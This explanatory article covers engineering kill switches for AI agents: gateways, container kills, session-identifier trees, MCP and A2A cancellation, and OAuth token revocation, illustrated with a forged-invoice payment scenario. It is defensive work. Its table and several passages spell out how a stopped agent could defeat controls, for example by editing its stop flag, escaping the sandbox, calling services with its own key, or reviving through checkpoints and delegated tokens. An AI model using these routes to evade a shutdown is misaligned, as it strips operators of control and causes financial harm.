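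The toggle only rejects tool calls, so the agent's 42 loops keep running and the model keeps responding to the rejections. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. If each loop sends a request with a 50,000-token history every 20 seconds, the 42 loops use 6.3 million tokens a minute, even though the agent can't pay anyone. Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, but the company is still paying for an agent it believes it has stopped.

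Restoring service carries a greater risk than the wasted tokens. MintMCP notes that most clients reconnect on demand, so calls that had been failing succeed at the next attempt without any action by the user. This is convenient for an employee who was reading a document, but if an agent has been repeatedly trying to pay a forged invoice since the stop, the payment goes through when an administrator restores access. The company should end the affected sessions before it reopens the gateway.

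If the batch script's payments pass through the gateway, the gateway stops all 270. But if the sandbox contains a working key for the payment service, the script can call the service directly and bypass the gateway. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests keeping keys away from the agent and using a proxy to add them to outgoing requests. If the only valid key is inside the gateway, a script that bypasses the gateway can't authenticate to the payment service. Whether a gateway meets Anderson's first condition therefore depends mostly on where the company keeps its keys.

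Commands that run inside the sandbox don't pass through a tool gateway, so an agent with a command-line tool could delete every file it has access to even while the gateway is blocking every call it receives.

A gateway is harder for an agent to tamper with because it runs on a different machine. MintMCP shows its toggle only to administrators with permission to change the organisation's settings. It deliberately keeps the Admin MCP available during a stop. Administrators use this separate server, which is reached by a different path, for tasks such as restarting a connector. An agent connected to it with an administrator's rights would keep those rights while its ordinary tools were off.

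Checking labels against the kill records takes only a few lines of code, but a commercial gateway also handles logins, logging and translation between protocols. A company that wants a check it can verify could put a much smaller program, which only compares each payment's labels with the kill records, directly in front of the payment service. This would protect only the payments, but they are what the company most needs to protect.

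### CrowdStrike's combined design

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, announced an AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, the company's product for monitoring agents, and was immediately available to Guardian customers, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. The chief executive, George Kurtz, said that people building agents had never had an off button before.

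Guardian has parts at all four enforcement points. CrowdStrike's product page, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, describes hooks inside coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, a sensor that watches processes and files on each computer, inspection of that computer's network traffic, and a gateway for AI traffic. According to CrowdStrike's press release, the kill switch lets an administrator terminate an agent where it runs, block it from restarting on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cut off its access to the company network. An audit trail records each action.

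This combination is sensible because terminating the agent on the computer could end a script that would keep running if only access to the model were cut off, and the block on relaunching prevents restarts, at least on the computers that the administrator selects. A controller that moved the agent to any other computer would get around the block.

Much of it was still only a plan. According to the press release, the stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning a computer that people or programs use. According to the product page in late November, the switch cuts off access to designated models and providers through the gateway. Stopping agents by type was "coming soon", and so was discovering agents on Linux, in Kubernetes and on other cloud systems, where an office agent like the one in accounts payable would probably run.

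The status of the other two actions is less clear. The press release describes the relaunch block and the network cut in the present tense, but the product page's account of the kill switch mentions neither. The earlier September version already did some blocking. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) described it as software that shuts down agents that security teams haven't approved.

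CrowdStrike (2026) described the gateway as "pre-beta" on 1 September, so the company had little time to build more before its conference that month. When asked at the conference about a kill switch for rogue agents, a company representative said CrowdStrike didn't have one in the form customers might expect, according to SiliconANGLE.

If the accounts-payable agent's requests went through CrowdStrike's gateway, the manager could have used the November version to cut the agent off from its model. The expenses and refunds agents would also have been cut off if they used the same model, and the batch script would have kept making payments. Stopping agents by type may not separate the three either. CrowdStrike uses "agent types" for the kinds of agent that a company permits on its computers, which suggests that the types are products such as Claude Code and Codex, and all three office agents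 could be built on the same product. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists rivals, including Straiker and JetStream Security, whose products can disable individual agents.

A company with access to all four points should choose the order that suits the harm. For the forged batch, the manager should first refuse payments at the gateway, which stops them whichever loop or script is sending them, as long as the gateway holds the key. Staff can then set the controller's target to zero, kill the containers and check for anything the agent started elsewhere. Cutting off the model can wait, because it won't stop the script and killing the containers will end the loops anyway. If the agent were deleting files in its sandbox, staff should kill the container first.

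| Enforcement point | Order it receives | What stops | What can go on running | How the agent could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag in the harness | A stored mark against the session | The loop, at its next check | Blocked calls, threads, background scripts | Edit the flag, or the harness that reads it |
| Process or container | A signal, or a write to `cgroup.kill` | All code in the process or group | Work started through outside services, and copies that a controller restarts | Escape the sandbox, or use the container software's control socket |
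| Network or model link | A changed firewall or proxy rule | New connections, or new output from the model | Local work, open connections, and scripts that don't need the model | Find a route that avoids the filter |
| Gateway | A kill record or a toggle | Model requests or tool calls that pass through it | Loops spending tokens if only tools are off, scripts if only the model is off | Call the service directly with its own key, or use an administrator's connection |

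## Stopping one session and everything it started

The company can stop the printing firm's session and everything it started only if each part carries the session's label. Those parts may include two sub-agents, a queued job and a payment run scheduled for tonight, and the program that runs each one may give it a new identifier.

These pieces of work form a tree with the session at its root. If the harness numbers the session 17, it can number the sub-agents 17/1 and 17/2. A helper that 17/2 starts becomes 17/2/1, so every identifier includes the identifiers of its ancestors. A program that retries a failed job should reuse the job's identifier. A queued message should carry its identifier outside the text the model reads, and a scheduled run's identifier should be stored with its schedule. Callahan argues in *Kill Switches for Autonomous AI Agents* that a session stop should cover the whole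 tree, including retries and linked tasks.

The harness has to keep track of the tree, because a model can lose track of the sub-agents it has started, especially after the harness has compacted its history. Kelly's *AI Agent Kill Switches*, written for Waxell, a vendor of agent controls, repeats the same advice from the AI monitoring company Arize.

Some jobs combine work from several sessions. If a nightly job collects approved invoices from all 40 sessions into one payment file, no single session's identifier fits the job. The harness should label each payment in the file with its session's identifier, so that stopping session 17 removes only that session's payment.

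### Session identifiers in current protocols

The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed its session identifier in the revision of 28 July. Until then, a tool server could give each client an identifier to repeat in a header on every request, and a gateway could group requests by that header. Now each request is independent, and any copy of the server can handle it. This makes large services easier to run, but a gateway can no longer stop a session by matching the old header.

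A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a half-built batch of payments, now issues a handle that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. According to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026), this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. A kill switch can't use the handle as a label, because the model fills it in.

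The July revision also documents where a request can carry trace context, the labels engineers use to follow one job through many programs. The harness could put the session's identifier there. But these labels are a convention for diagnosing faults, so a client may leave them out. The gateway would have to refuse unlabelled requests and make sure only the harness can write the label.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating work from one agent to another, has kept an identifier for conversations, the context ID, which groups related tasks and messages (*Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*). A remote agent can create its own context ID and reject one that the caller proposes, so the harness needs to record which context IDs belong to session 17.

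### The order of the steps

A program that stops session 17 has four steps to carry out:

1. Write a kill record for 17 to permanent storage.
2. Make every program that starts work, and every enforcement point, refuse anything that is 17 or has 17 among its ancestors.
3. List the session and its descendants, whether running, queued or scheduled, and end them.
4. List them again, and repeat until the list is empty.

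The kill record has to survive a restart. Cohorte AI's *Kill Switches*, the documentation for an agent-monitoring library, warns that unless the developer has set up saving to disk, a restart clears all kill records and the stopped agent comes back. A more basic weakness is that the library's kill record doesn't stop the session by itself. It makes the monitor discard the session's events, but the function that records events returns the same empty value whether or not the session has been killed. Unless the developer adds a separate check, the session keeps working without being logged.

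Doing these steps by hand is slow. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large organisations, demonstrated an AI Kill Switch in May 2026, but customers could not use it yet. In the meantime, a user could cancel a running workflow from a menu on its card. If that failed, an administrator could end the underlying jobs, such as "Update AIA agent messages", or filter a table of execution plans for those in progress and cancel the stuck ones.

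Preventing further runs required switching off the agent's trigger as a separate step. It is better to do this before ending anything, as with a controller that restarts pods.

### A sub-agent that escapes the list

Suppose each sub-agent runs as its own process, and the stop program skips the first two steps. It reads the list once and kills whatever is on it. Meanwhile, sub-agent 17/2 has found no duplicate invoices and starts 17/2/1 to send the payment.

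| Time | Killing only what is on the list | Writing a kill record and checking ancestors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:00:00 | The program lists 17, 17/1 and 17/2 | The program writes a kill record for 17, then lists the same three |
| 14:00:01 | 17/2 starts 17/2/1 | 17/2 asks to start 17/2/1, and the harness refuses |
| 14:00:02 | The program kills the three it listed | The program kills the three it listed |
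| 14:00:03 | The program reports that session 17 has stopped | The program lists again, finds nothing and reports that session 17 has stopped |
| 14:00:06 | 17/2/1 pays the forged invoice, and the company loses £4,200 | No payment goes out |

Reading the list a second time would probably catch 17/2/1, unless it had already started a child of its own and exited. If each sub-agent in a chain starts another, there could always be one that the latest reading of the list missed.

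To close this gap, the harness has to check for kill records all the way up to the root. The new sub-agent, 17/2/1, has no kill record because it has only just been created, and its parent, 17/2, has none either. The harness may start a session or sub-agent, and a gateway may admit a call from it, only if neither it nor any of its ancestors has a kill record. For 17/2/1 this takes three lookups. Testing only whether the identifier begins with "17" would be quicker, but it would also stop session 170.

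A sub-agent can still start after the kill, even if the harness checks for a kill record first. The harness might check at 13:59:59, find no record, and then take five seconds to start 17/2/1 on another machine. The sub-agent would be missing from the lists at 14:00:00 and 14:00:03, so the gateway also has to check every call. When 17/2/1 tries to pay at 14:00:06, the gateway finds the kill record for 17 and refuses. But the sub-agent is still running and can do anything that doesn't pass through an enforcement point, so the program should keep listing until the longest possible start time has passed.

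A better solution is for the harness to check the ancestors and add the new sub-agent to the list in a single database transaction, which no other change can interrupt. If the kill records are in the same database, every sub-agent is either on the list before the record for 17 appears or refused afterwards. From then on the list can only shrink, so the program will finish as long as each kill succeeds. Sub-agents that are still starting must also be on the list, and should check the kill records again before they do anything.

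Some systems store only the parent of each piece of work instead of the full path, so they have to keep entries for parents that have finished. If 17/2 finishes and the system deletes its entry, a search upwards from 17/2/1 will never reach 17.

### What a cancellation request guarantees

The company can kill loops on its own servers without anyone's consent, but if a loop has handed work to somebody else's tool or agent, it can usually only ask that party to stop.

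The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) lets the harness cancel a request it has sent. For a tool running as a local program, the harness sends a message with the request's number. For a tool on the web, it closes the connection that would have carried the reply, and the server must treat that as a cancellation. Killing the harness therefore cancels its open web requests if their connections close. The server should then stop working on them, but it may ignore a cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished or can't cancel that kind of work. The server isn't supposed to reply to a cancelled request, so the harness may never learn what happened.

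A server can also answer a tool call with a task, which runs in the background while the harness polls for its status. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server alone determines which calls become tasks, provided the harness has declared support for them. Closing the connection doesn't cancel a task. To cancel it, the harness has to send a separate request, which the server must acknowledge but doesn't have to act on. If the harness stops, the same payment tool could therefore drop one payment and continue another, depending on which call had become a task. A harness that doesn't declare support for tasks avoids this problem, but it may be unable to use tools that only run as tasks.

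The July revision removed the request for listing tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both protocols, explains that without sessions a server can't easily tell which tasks belong to which scope. It calls the removal the safer design, and it probably is, since a careless list could show one customer's tasks to another. But the harness now has to keep its own list. The rules let a harness delete everything it knows about a task as soon as it has asked for cancellation. A stop program should keep the task's identifier and keep checking with the server until it reports that the task has completed, failed or been cancelled.

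In A2A, too, the remote agent tries to cancel a task, but the specification warns that "success is not guaranteed". The agent may not support cancellation at that stage, and it returns an error if the task has already finished. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says callers should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, if the agent supports this. A caller that stops receiving updates therefore still has to check whether the work has stopped.

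The specification has no operation for cancelling everything under one context ID, so the caller has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time. Each page of the list holds 50 tasks by default and 100 at most, with the most recently updated first. A task that starts after the caller has read the first page goes to the top of the list, so the later pages won't include it. The caller may also miss a task on the second page if an update moves it to the top before the caller reads that page.

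The remote agent may also have sub-agents of its own. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the remote agent as opaque, meaning that the caller sees its tasks and their states but not its tools, memory or plans. The payables company can't list the descendants of an agent that another firm runs, but it can refuse that agent's calls to the company's payment tool, as long as they still carry the identifier 17.

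Frameworks give the company more control because it runs the code itself. LangChain makes a widely used agent framework, and its *Cancel Runs* page describes a command that can cancel several runs at once, chosen by conversation and run or by status. In LangChain's JavaScript library, though, a cancellation signal takes effect between steps. *How to cancel execution*, also from LangChain, says that connections to particular models or data sources may handle the signal differently or not at all.

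OpenAI's toolkit for building agents can cancel a streamed run immediately or let the current turn finish first. The calling program should keep reading the run's output until the output ends, because the toolkit may still be saving the session's history. An operator who kills the process before then could lose some of that history as evidence.

Cancelling a parent agent doesn't always cancel its sub-agents. In Eino, a framework from the open-source group CloudWeGo, an urgent message can make an agent stop at the next safe point and start again with the new message. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* explains that this stop doesn't automatically extend to nested sub-agents, so they may keep running. If the developer has set a timeout and it runs out, the framework cancels the agent immediately and ends the sub-agents too.

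The opposite problem arises when an operator stops only a sub-agent, such as 17/2. The main loop receives a failure instead of a result, and its model may start a new sub-agent, 17/3, to do the same job. A kill record for 17/2 doesn't cover 17/3, so if the job itself is harmful, the operator should stop the whole session.

### How a stopped session comes back

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, copies of a run's state from which the work can continue. According to LangChain's *cancel run*, the run and its checkpoints remain available after an ordinary cancellation, and a developer can resume or branch off from a checkpoint. LangChain also describes a rollback option, which stops the run and then deletes it and its checkpoints. Rollback prevents anyone from reviving the run this way, but it destroys material that an investigator would want. It is better to keep the checkpoints and have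 the program that loads them check for a kill record. Any branch from an old checkpoint should keep 17 among its ancestors, even if the framework gives the branch a new number.

Approving an old request can also restart a stopped session. OpenAI's *Results and state* describes results that contain pending approvals and a snapshot for resuming the run. Suppose the agent asks for permission to pay the forged invoice, and a manager stops the session on Monday before anyone answers. On Tuesday, a colleague who doesn't know about the stop approves the request. If the software then loads the snapshot without checking the kill records, the agent pays the invoice. Withdrawing the request as part of the stop would also avoid confusing the colleague.

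Automatic retries are harder to notice because they may have new identifiers. Under the July rules of the Model Context Protocol, a client that loses its connection during a request must send the request again under a new number. If an operator cuts the connection at a proxy, the server treats this as a cancellation, but the harness may handle it as a network fault and repeat the payment request. A kill record for the old request number won't match the retry, but one for session 17 will if the harness puts the session's identifier on the retry.

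People also restart stopped work. According to the A2A Protocol's *life of a task*, a finished or cancelled A2A task can't restart, but a user can start a follow-up task under the same context ID. The specification encourages agents to use the earlier conversation when they respond. A clerk who types "please carry on" the next morning may therefore get a new task with the forged invoice already in its history. A kill record on the context ID, rather than on the old task, would prevent this.

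The clerk should also see why the session stopped. Otherwise she may upload the same invoice in a new session, and stopping the first session can't prevent that because the two aren't connected.

Kill records should last at least as long as anything that could bring the session back. If the company deletes the records after a day but its queue keeps failed jobs for a week, a job from session 17 could return on the third day and pass every check.

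Memory is the hardest route to close. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and session 17 may have saved one with the printing firm's "new" bank details. If so, session 58 could read that note a week later while handling a genuine invoice from the same firm, and pay the forger. Session 58 isn't a descendant of session 17, so its calls pass every ancestor check. Even without such notes, a framework may keep a cancelled run's messages. Agno's *agent run cancel persistence* shows a program reading these messages back from its database.

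The harness can reduce the risk by labelling each note with the identifier of the session that wrote it. Stopping session 17 would then also set aside its notes and those of its descendants until somebody had reviewed them. This works well if the stop comes early. If 20 other sessions have already read a note and saved their own conclusions, the company would also need a record of what each session had read, which few companies are likely to keep. Without one, it would be safer to stop the whole agent and clean its memory before restarting it.

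## Stopping one agent everywhere: identity and credentials

The company's gateway can stop the whole accounts-payable agent by checking the labels that the harness attaches to each call. A bank or cloud provider receives a credential instead of those labels, so it can distinguish the accounts-payable agent from the company's other agents only if that agent has its own credential.

### An identity for each agent

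Companies often give several programs one service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose the accounts-payable, expenses and refunds agents all log in to the payment service as "finance-bot". Disabling finance-bot stops all three, so a manager who isn't sure an alarm is real has a good reason to wait. The manager can't tell from the payment service's log which agent made a payment, because all three agents' payments are listed under the same name.

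If the agent uses a clerk's login, disabling that login also locks the clerk out, just when the company needs her to check invoices by hand. An agent that works for 12 clerks may hold tokens for 12 accounts, so disabling one account still leaves it with access to the other 11. Microsoft also warns that a user's access may continue for some time after an administrator starts to revoke it.

JetStream Security's kill switch relies on each agent having its own identity and permissions. JetStream keeps a map of these permissions that also names the person accountable for each agent. According to Help Net Security, the switch uses the map to find and revoke one agent's permissions, while other agents keep theirs. These are the vendor's claims. The switch can only revoke permissions recorded in the map, so it would miss a payment key that a developer had pasted into a script without recording it.

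Microsoft offers agent identities in Entra, its service for managing logins. An administrator creates them from a shared template called a blueprint. Microsoft gives the example of a sales assistant deployed as separate agents for North America, South America and customers of different sizes. The administrator can disable one agent's identity, or disable the blueprint to stop them all.

According to Microsoft, the blueprint also holds the credentials that its agents use to request tokens. Anyone who copies those credentials could presumably request tokens for every agent made from the blueprint, so disabling one agent's identity after a theft would not be enough. But disabling the blueprint may also cause agents to fail in other organisations that use it, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

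Entra can also block agents with Conditional Access policies, which are rules about when to issue a token. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* gives steps for creating three policies that cover a whole organisation. The steps end by setting each policy to "report-only", which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it. This is sensible for a trial, but an operator who follows the steps in an emergency still has to switch the policies on.

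EntraDiff reports that a policy aimed at agent identities also doesn't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra treats the user as the subject of the request. Disabling the agent's identity should still work, since the agent needs that identity to exchange the user's token for one it can use elsewhere. A policy for "all agent identities" would presumably also miss some older agents that have only an ordinary application account instead of an agent identity.

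### MuleSoft's kill switch as announced and as documented

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch is an example of what a company can do once each agent has a verified name. In early September 2026, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* described a check on requests to model proxies, the gateways agents use to reach their models.

1. The company registers each agent under a unique name and sets up its login system to put that name in the agent's tokens. The tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed pieces of text containing statements called claims.
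2. When a request arrives, the proxy verifies the token and publishes its claims to the other checks.
3. The kill switch reads the claim that names the agent. In MuleSoft's example, this is the subject of the "actor" claim. A separate claim names the person the agent is working for.
4. The switch compares the name with a list of blocked agents, character by character, and refuses the request if it finds an exact match.

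The check is deterministic, because the model doesn't write the claim. The match is exact and case-sensitive, so an administrator who types "AP-agent" into the list won't block "ap-agent". Normally nobody needs to type the name, because an operator reviews a flagged agent in the console and presses a button to quarantine it.

The switch works only on gateways that customers run themselves, and only at proxies that carry its policy. An administrator has to apply the policy to each proxy separately, so if the company has protected four of its five model proxies, the quarantined agent can still use the fifth. Quarantine cuts off the model at the protected proxies, but the batch script would keep making payments, even though the documentation says quarantine "stops the agent from acting".

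MuleSoft promised considerably more in July 2026. It offered a choice of scopes, from a single request to a whole tenant (a customer's entire account), as well as a soft stop that lets current work finish and a hard stop that cuts traffic immediately. Killing an agent would also instantly revoke its tokens and block its credentials. The company repeated most of this in *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise* and said the new features were available now.

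When MuleSoft announced general availability, it kept the four scopes but described only the hard stop and no longer mentioned revoking tokens. It added that neighbouring agents would refuse a quarantined agent's requests.

| | July announcement | General-availability post | Documentation, early September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What an operator can stop | A request, session, agent or tenant | The same four | An agent |
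| Kind of stop | Soft or hard | Hard | Requests refused |
| Tokens | Revoked instantly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Where it acts | The gateway and the agent's credentials | Every model proxy, and neighbouring agents | Model proxies that carry the policy |

The entries from June to 23 October in MuleSoft's *Omni Gateway Release Notes* (2026) don't mention the kill switch, so they give no sign that the missing parts were added later. MuleSoft may have built more than it has documented, but the published instructions don't explain how to stop one session or revoke a token, so a customer who needs to do either should ask for a demonstration.

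### Why a disabled agent can keep working

An agent usually gets its tokens from an issuer, also called an authorization server. Under OAuth, the most widely used standard, the issuer often provides two kinds of token. The agent presents an access token with each call to a service. When that token expires, the agent uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new access token without anyone logging in again.

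An access token can be self-contained, like the JWTs that MuleSoft reads. It contains the agent's name, permissions and expiry time, all protected by the issuer's signature. The payment service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. If a manager disables the agent, the issuer stops issuing it new tokens, but the payment service still accepts the old one until it expires.

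Okta, which sells login systems, has a kill switch with this limitation. According to Okta's support page, to keep an agent from getting new tokens, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. Existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. If the expenses and refunds agents get their tokens from the same authorization server, disabling it will stop them too.

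Okta says in a product announcement that its Universal Logout for AI Agents can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. This may not happen when an administrator disables the agent. Okta describes revocation as a separate action on its support page, and its datasheet claims only that manual deactivation prevents new token requests and future authorisations.

Revoking an agent may not invalidate its existing tokens. In GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, documentation for an access-control system, suspending an agent is reversible and revoking it is permanent. Both stop other parties from delegating new work to the agent, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire. The recommended procedure is to suspend the agent, investigate, and revoke it if the suspicion proves correct. This protects against an irreversible mistake, but an attacker with a stolen token can keep using it until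 it expires, even after the agent is revoked.

### The arithmetic of token lifetimes

Suppose the issuer gives the agent a 60-minute token at 14:00 and the manager disables the agent at 14:10. The token still works for another 50 minutes, until 15:00. A script using that token to send one £4,200 payment every ten seconds could send 300 more payments in that time, worth £1,260,000.

If a token lasts *L* minutes and the manager disables the agent when the token is *x* minutes old, the agent keeps access for another *L* − *x* minutes. In the worst case, the agent has just renewed its token and keeps access for all *L* minutes. A company that relies on expiry alone therefore can't promise to end access within *D* minutes if *D* is less than *L*.

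With five-minute tokens, the agent renews at 14:05 and again at 14:10. If the last renewal comes just before the manager's order, access ends at 14:15, after 30 more payments worth £126,000. If the order comes first, the issuer refuses the renewal and access ends at once. A short-lived token works like a lease, a permission that lapses unless somebody renews it.

Services may accept a token briefly after it expires, to allow for differences between their clocks and the issuer's. Microsoft's standard .NET library for checking tokens allows five minutes by default. That barely matters for a 60-minute token, but it doubles the life of a five-minute one, so a company that uses short-lived tokens should reduce the allowance.

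Shorter lifetimes also give the issuer more work. If each of the agent's 42 loops has its own token, 60-minute tokens need 42 renewals an hour and five-minute tokens need 504, which any issuer could manage. At a large company with 10,000 loops, each holding tokens for three services, the same change would raise renewals from about eight a second to 100.

Engineers worry more about depending on the issuer than about the volume of renewals. If the issuer fails for ten minutes and renewals are evenly spread, about seven of the 42 loops will lose access with 60-minute tokens, and all 42 will with five-minute tokens. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes in Entra but gave them up as a general remedy because they made the service less reliable and annoyed users without removing the risk, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the German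 security firm ERNW. Short lifetimes suit agents better than people because an agent can renew its token every five minutes without annoying a user.

### Cancelling a token and checking it at each use

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request in which a client sends a token to its issuer to have it cancelled before it expires. The issuer must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. An issuer that supports both should, when it cancels a refresh token, also cancel the access tokens based on the same permission.

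The request to cancel a token was designed for a program cleaning up after a user logs out, and it is awkward as a kill switch. The sender needs the token itself, which a security team probably doesn't have. It also needs the client's own credentials, because the issuer checks that the token belongs to the client asking to cancel it. The issuer returns the same success code whether it has cancelled the token or doesn't recognise it, so an operator who pastes in a damaged copy will still see a success code. If the issuer has an administrative command to revoke everything that belongs to one agent, that is much more useful.

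Cancelling a self-contained token at the issuer doesn't affect a payment service that never checks the token with the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a way to make this check. When the service receives a token, it sends it to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active. If the token has been cancelled, the issuer returns "false" and the service refuses the call. This works both for self-contained tokens and for tokens that are only reference numbers for a record at the issuer.

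If each of the 42 loops calls the payment service every 20 seconds, the service has to check tokens with the authorization server 7,560 times an hour. Storing each answer for five minutes reduces that to roughly 500, but Richer warns that stored answers may be out of date, so a cancelled token may keep working for another five minutes. Tokens that expire after five minutes give about the same load and delay, with less to build. Introspection is therefore most useful for services such as payments, where the company can check the token on every call.

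Gateways can also cache these answers. Since September 2026, MuleSoft's gateway has let connected customers set how long one of its token checks caches a validated token. An engineer who raises this setting to speed up the gateway also lengthens the time the company takes to cut off an agent, and may not know that a kill switch depends on the setting.

### Sending the news to the services

The issuer can instead notify services when something changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending these notices, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines specific ones, including one for a revoked session. A service that receives this notice can refuse a token even if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired.

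Microsoft's version is called continuous access evaluation (CAE). It sends a message to participating services when, for example, an administrator disables a user's account or revokes the user's refresh tokens. Microsoft Entra supports neither of the OAuth requests described above. According to Insinuator, Microsoft considers checking every call with the issuer too resource-intensive at its scale.

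ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft's own services. Of the 740 services whose tokens it could read, 33 supported CAE. Azure Key Vault, which stores companies' keys and passwords, showed no sign of support. ERNW then triggered each documented event three times against four services and tried the old token every ten seconds. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused it within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, which programs use to access most of Microsoft's office data, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event.

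Insinuator acknowledges that three measurements can't establish a maximum. When Microsoft introduced CAE, it warned that customers might observe delays of up to 15 minutes, but it didn't guarantee that limit. A company should use 15 minutes for *D* unless Microsoft commits to a smaller figure.

Programs also have to ask for CAE each time they request a token. The testers found that Microsoft's own programs often requested ordinary tokens from services that supported CAE. Someone with a stolen refresh token could deliberately request an ordinary access token, which no CAE message can cancel. Tokens with CAE can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on messages to cancel them. Only seven of the 33 services issued such long tokens in the tests, and an administrator can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

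Those tests concerned users' accounts. For software accounts, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says that CAE covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph. Access is revoked when the account is disabled, deleted or found to be at high risk. CAE could therefore stop the accounts-payable agent from reading the company's mailboxes, if the agent's type of account qualifies, but it wouldn't affect a payment token.

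An administrator can also use a single command to declare an application compromised. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026), Entra then revokes the application's access through CAE, so the company doesn't have the usual wait for access to expire. Users can sign in to the application again afterwards, so the administrator also needs a policy that blocks applications marked as risky.

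### Cloud sessions and other companies' keys

Cloud providers issue temporary credentials. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program takes on a role (a named set of permissions) and receives credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. The credentials stay valid until they expire, but an administrator can make them useless by adding a rule to the role that denies every request made with credentials issued before a chosen time.

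The rule affects everyone using the role, so if the three office agents share it, all three lose access. They can regain access by taking on the role again, and so can the accounts-payable agent unless the administrator has already removed its permission to do so. Giving each agent a separate role avoids disrupting the others. The rule can also target a single session if the harness gave that session a recognisable name when taking on the role.

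Many API keys have no expiry date, and only the provider that issued a key can cancel it. Stopping the agent, or deleting the key from the company's own storage, leaves every other copy working. For example, if the company has given an invoice-scanning firm a key to its supplier records, the firm's copy works until somebody cancels the key with the provider. The company needs a list of each agent's keys and their providers, and someone who can log in to each provider at any hour.

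Keeping keys in a vault reduces the number of copies. In the design MuleSoft describes, developers write only a reference to a key, and the gateway fetches the key when a call needs it. When an administrator replaces a key in the vault, every program that uses the reference switches to the new key at its next call. This can defeat a stop, because if the company cancels the old payment key and puts a new one in the vault, the accounts-payable agent will start using the new key too. The company has to block the agent's access to the reference before replacing the key.

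### Tokens passed along a chain of agents

When one agent calls another, the second may exchange the token it received for a new one that a further service will accept. The OAuth standard for token exchange, published in 2020, doesn't tie the life of the new token to that of the old one, so cancelling the old token may leave the new one valid.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent gets a 60-minute token at 13:59 and passes it to a bank-transfer agent. The manager disables the accounts-payable agent at 14:00. At 14:58, the bank-transfer agent exchanges the token for a new one that lasts until 15:58. Another program exchanges that one at 15:57 and can act until 16:57, almost three hours after the stop. A chain of *n* tokens that each last *L* minutes can keep the stopped agent's permission valid for nearly *n* × *L* minutes after the stop.

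An issuer can bring this back to *L* by never letting a new token outlast the one it replaces. It can do better by checking every agent in the chain for a kill record before each exchange. In the example, it would then refuse the exchange at 14:58, and the permission would end with the first token at 14:59. GDP Labs' system similarly refuses new delegations in any chain that includes a revoked agent.

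Services further along the chain may not recognise the stopped agent. A token that follows the exchange standard names the current actor in its main "actor" claim and may list earlier actors inside that claim. Under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the current actor. MuleSoft's example setting also checks only the current actor, so a call by the bank-transfer agent for the stopped agent would pass. If the company wants its stop to cover delegated work, its own gateway should refuse any call with a stopped agent anywhere in the chain, just as it refuses sub-agents whose ancestors have a kill record.

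### Stop issuing, revoke, then end the processes

Once the gateway is refusing the forged batch's payments, the company stops issuing new tokens and keys to the agent, revokes those the agent already has, and ends the agent's processes.

In the table's example, staff take one step at 14:00, the next at 14:01 and the last at 14:02. Tokens last 60 minutes, services refuse a revoked token at once, and a controller restarts any process that dies.

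| Order | What happens | When the last token stops working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop issuing, revoke, end processes | The agent can't replace its tokens after staff revoke them | 14:01 |
| Revoke, stop issuing, end processes | The agent's next call fails, and it gets a new token seconds after 14:00 | About 15:00 |
| End processes, revoke, stop issuing | The controller starts a replacement, which gets a new token after the revocation at 14:01 | About 15:01 |

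In the second order, staff end the processes at 14:02, but a script or an attacker with a copy of the new token can keep using it. The third order is worse, because the replacement is still running. Neither failure requires a clever agent, because ordinary harnesses automatically renew a rejected token, and a revoked token looks much like an expired one.

Ending the processes first can also destroy the only copy of a refresh token that staff can reach, if that copy is in the harness's memory. Nobody can then send OAuth's standard request to cancel the token, and a thief's copy would still work. Disabling the agent first can also prevent cancellation, because the issuer may reject the request from a disabled client. Staff should find out in advance whether their issuer has an administrative command that avoids both problems.

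If a token request is already under way when staff disable the agent, the issuer may still complete it. Staff should therefore wait until the issuer confirms that the agent is disabled, then revoke every token issued up to that point. On AWS, this means setting the denial rule's cut-off to a time after the agent's permissions were changed.

If staff had to kill the container first to protect files in the sandbox, they still have to stop issuing credentials to the agent and revoke the ones it holds. They then have to end any replacement container that started in the meantime.

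Staff should issue new credentials when they bring the agent back. With some issuers, re-enabling an agent may make its old refresh tokens usable again if nobody revoked them, and the company can't be sure it holds the only copies.

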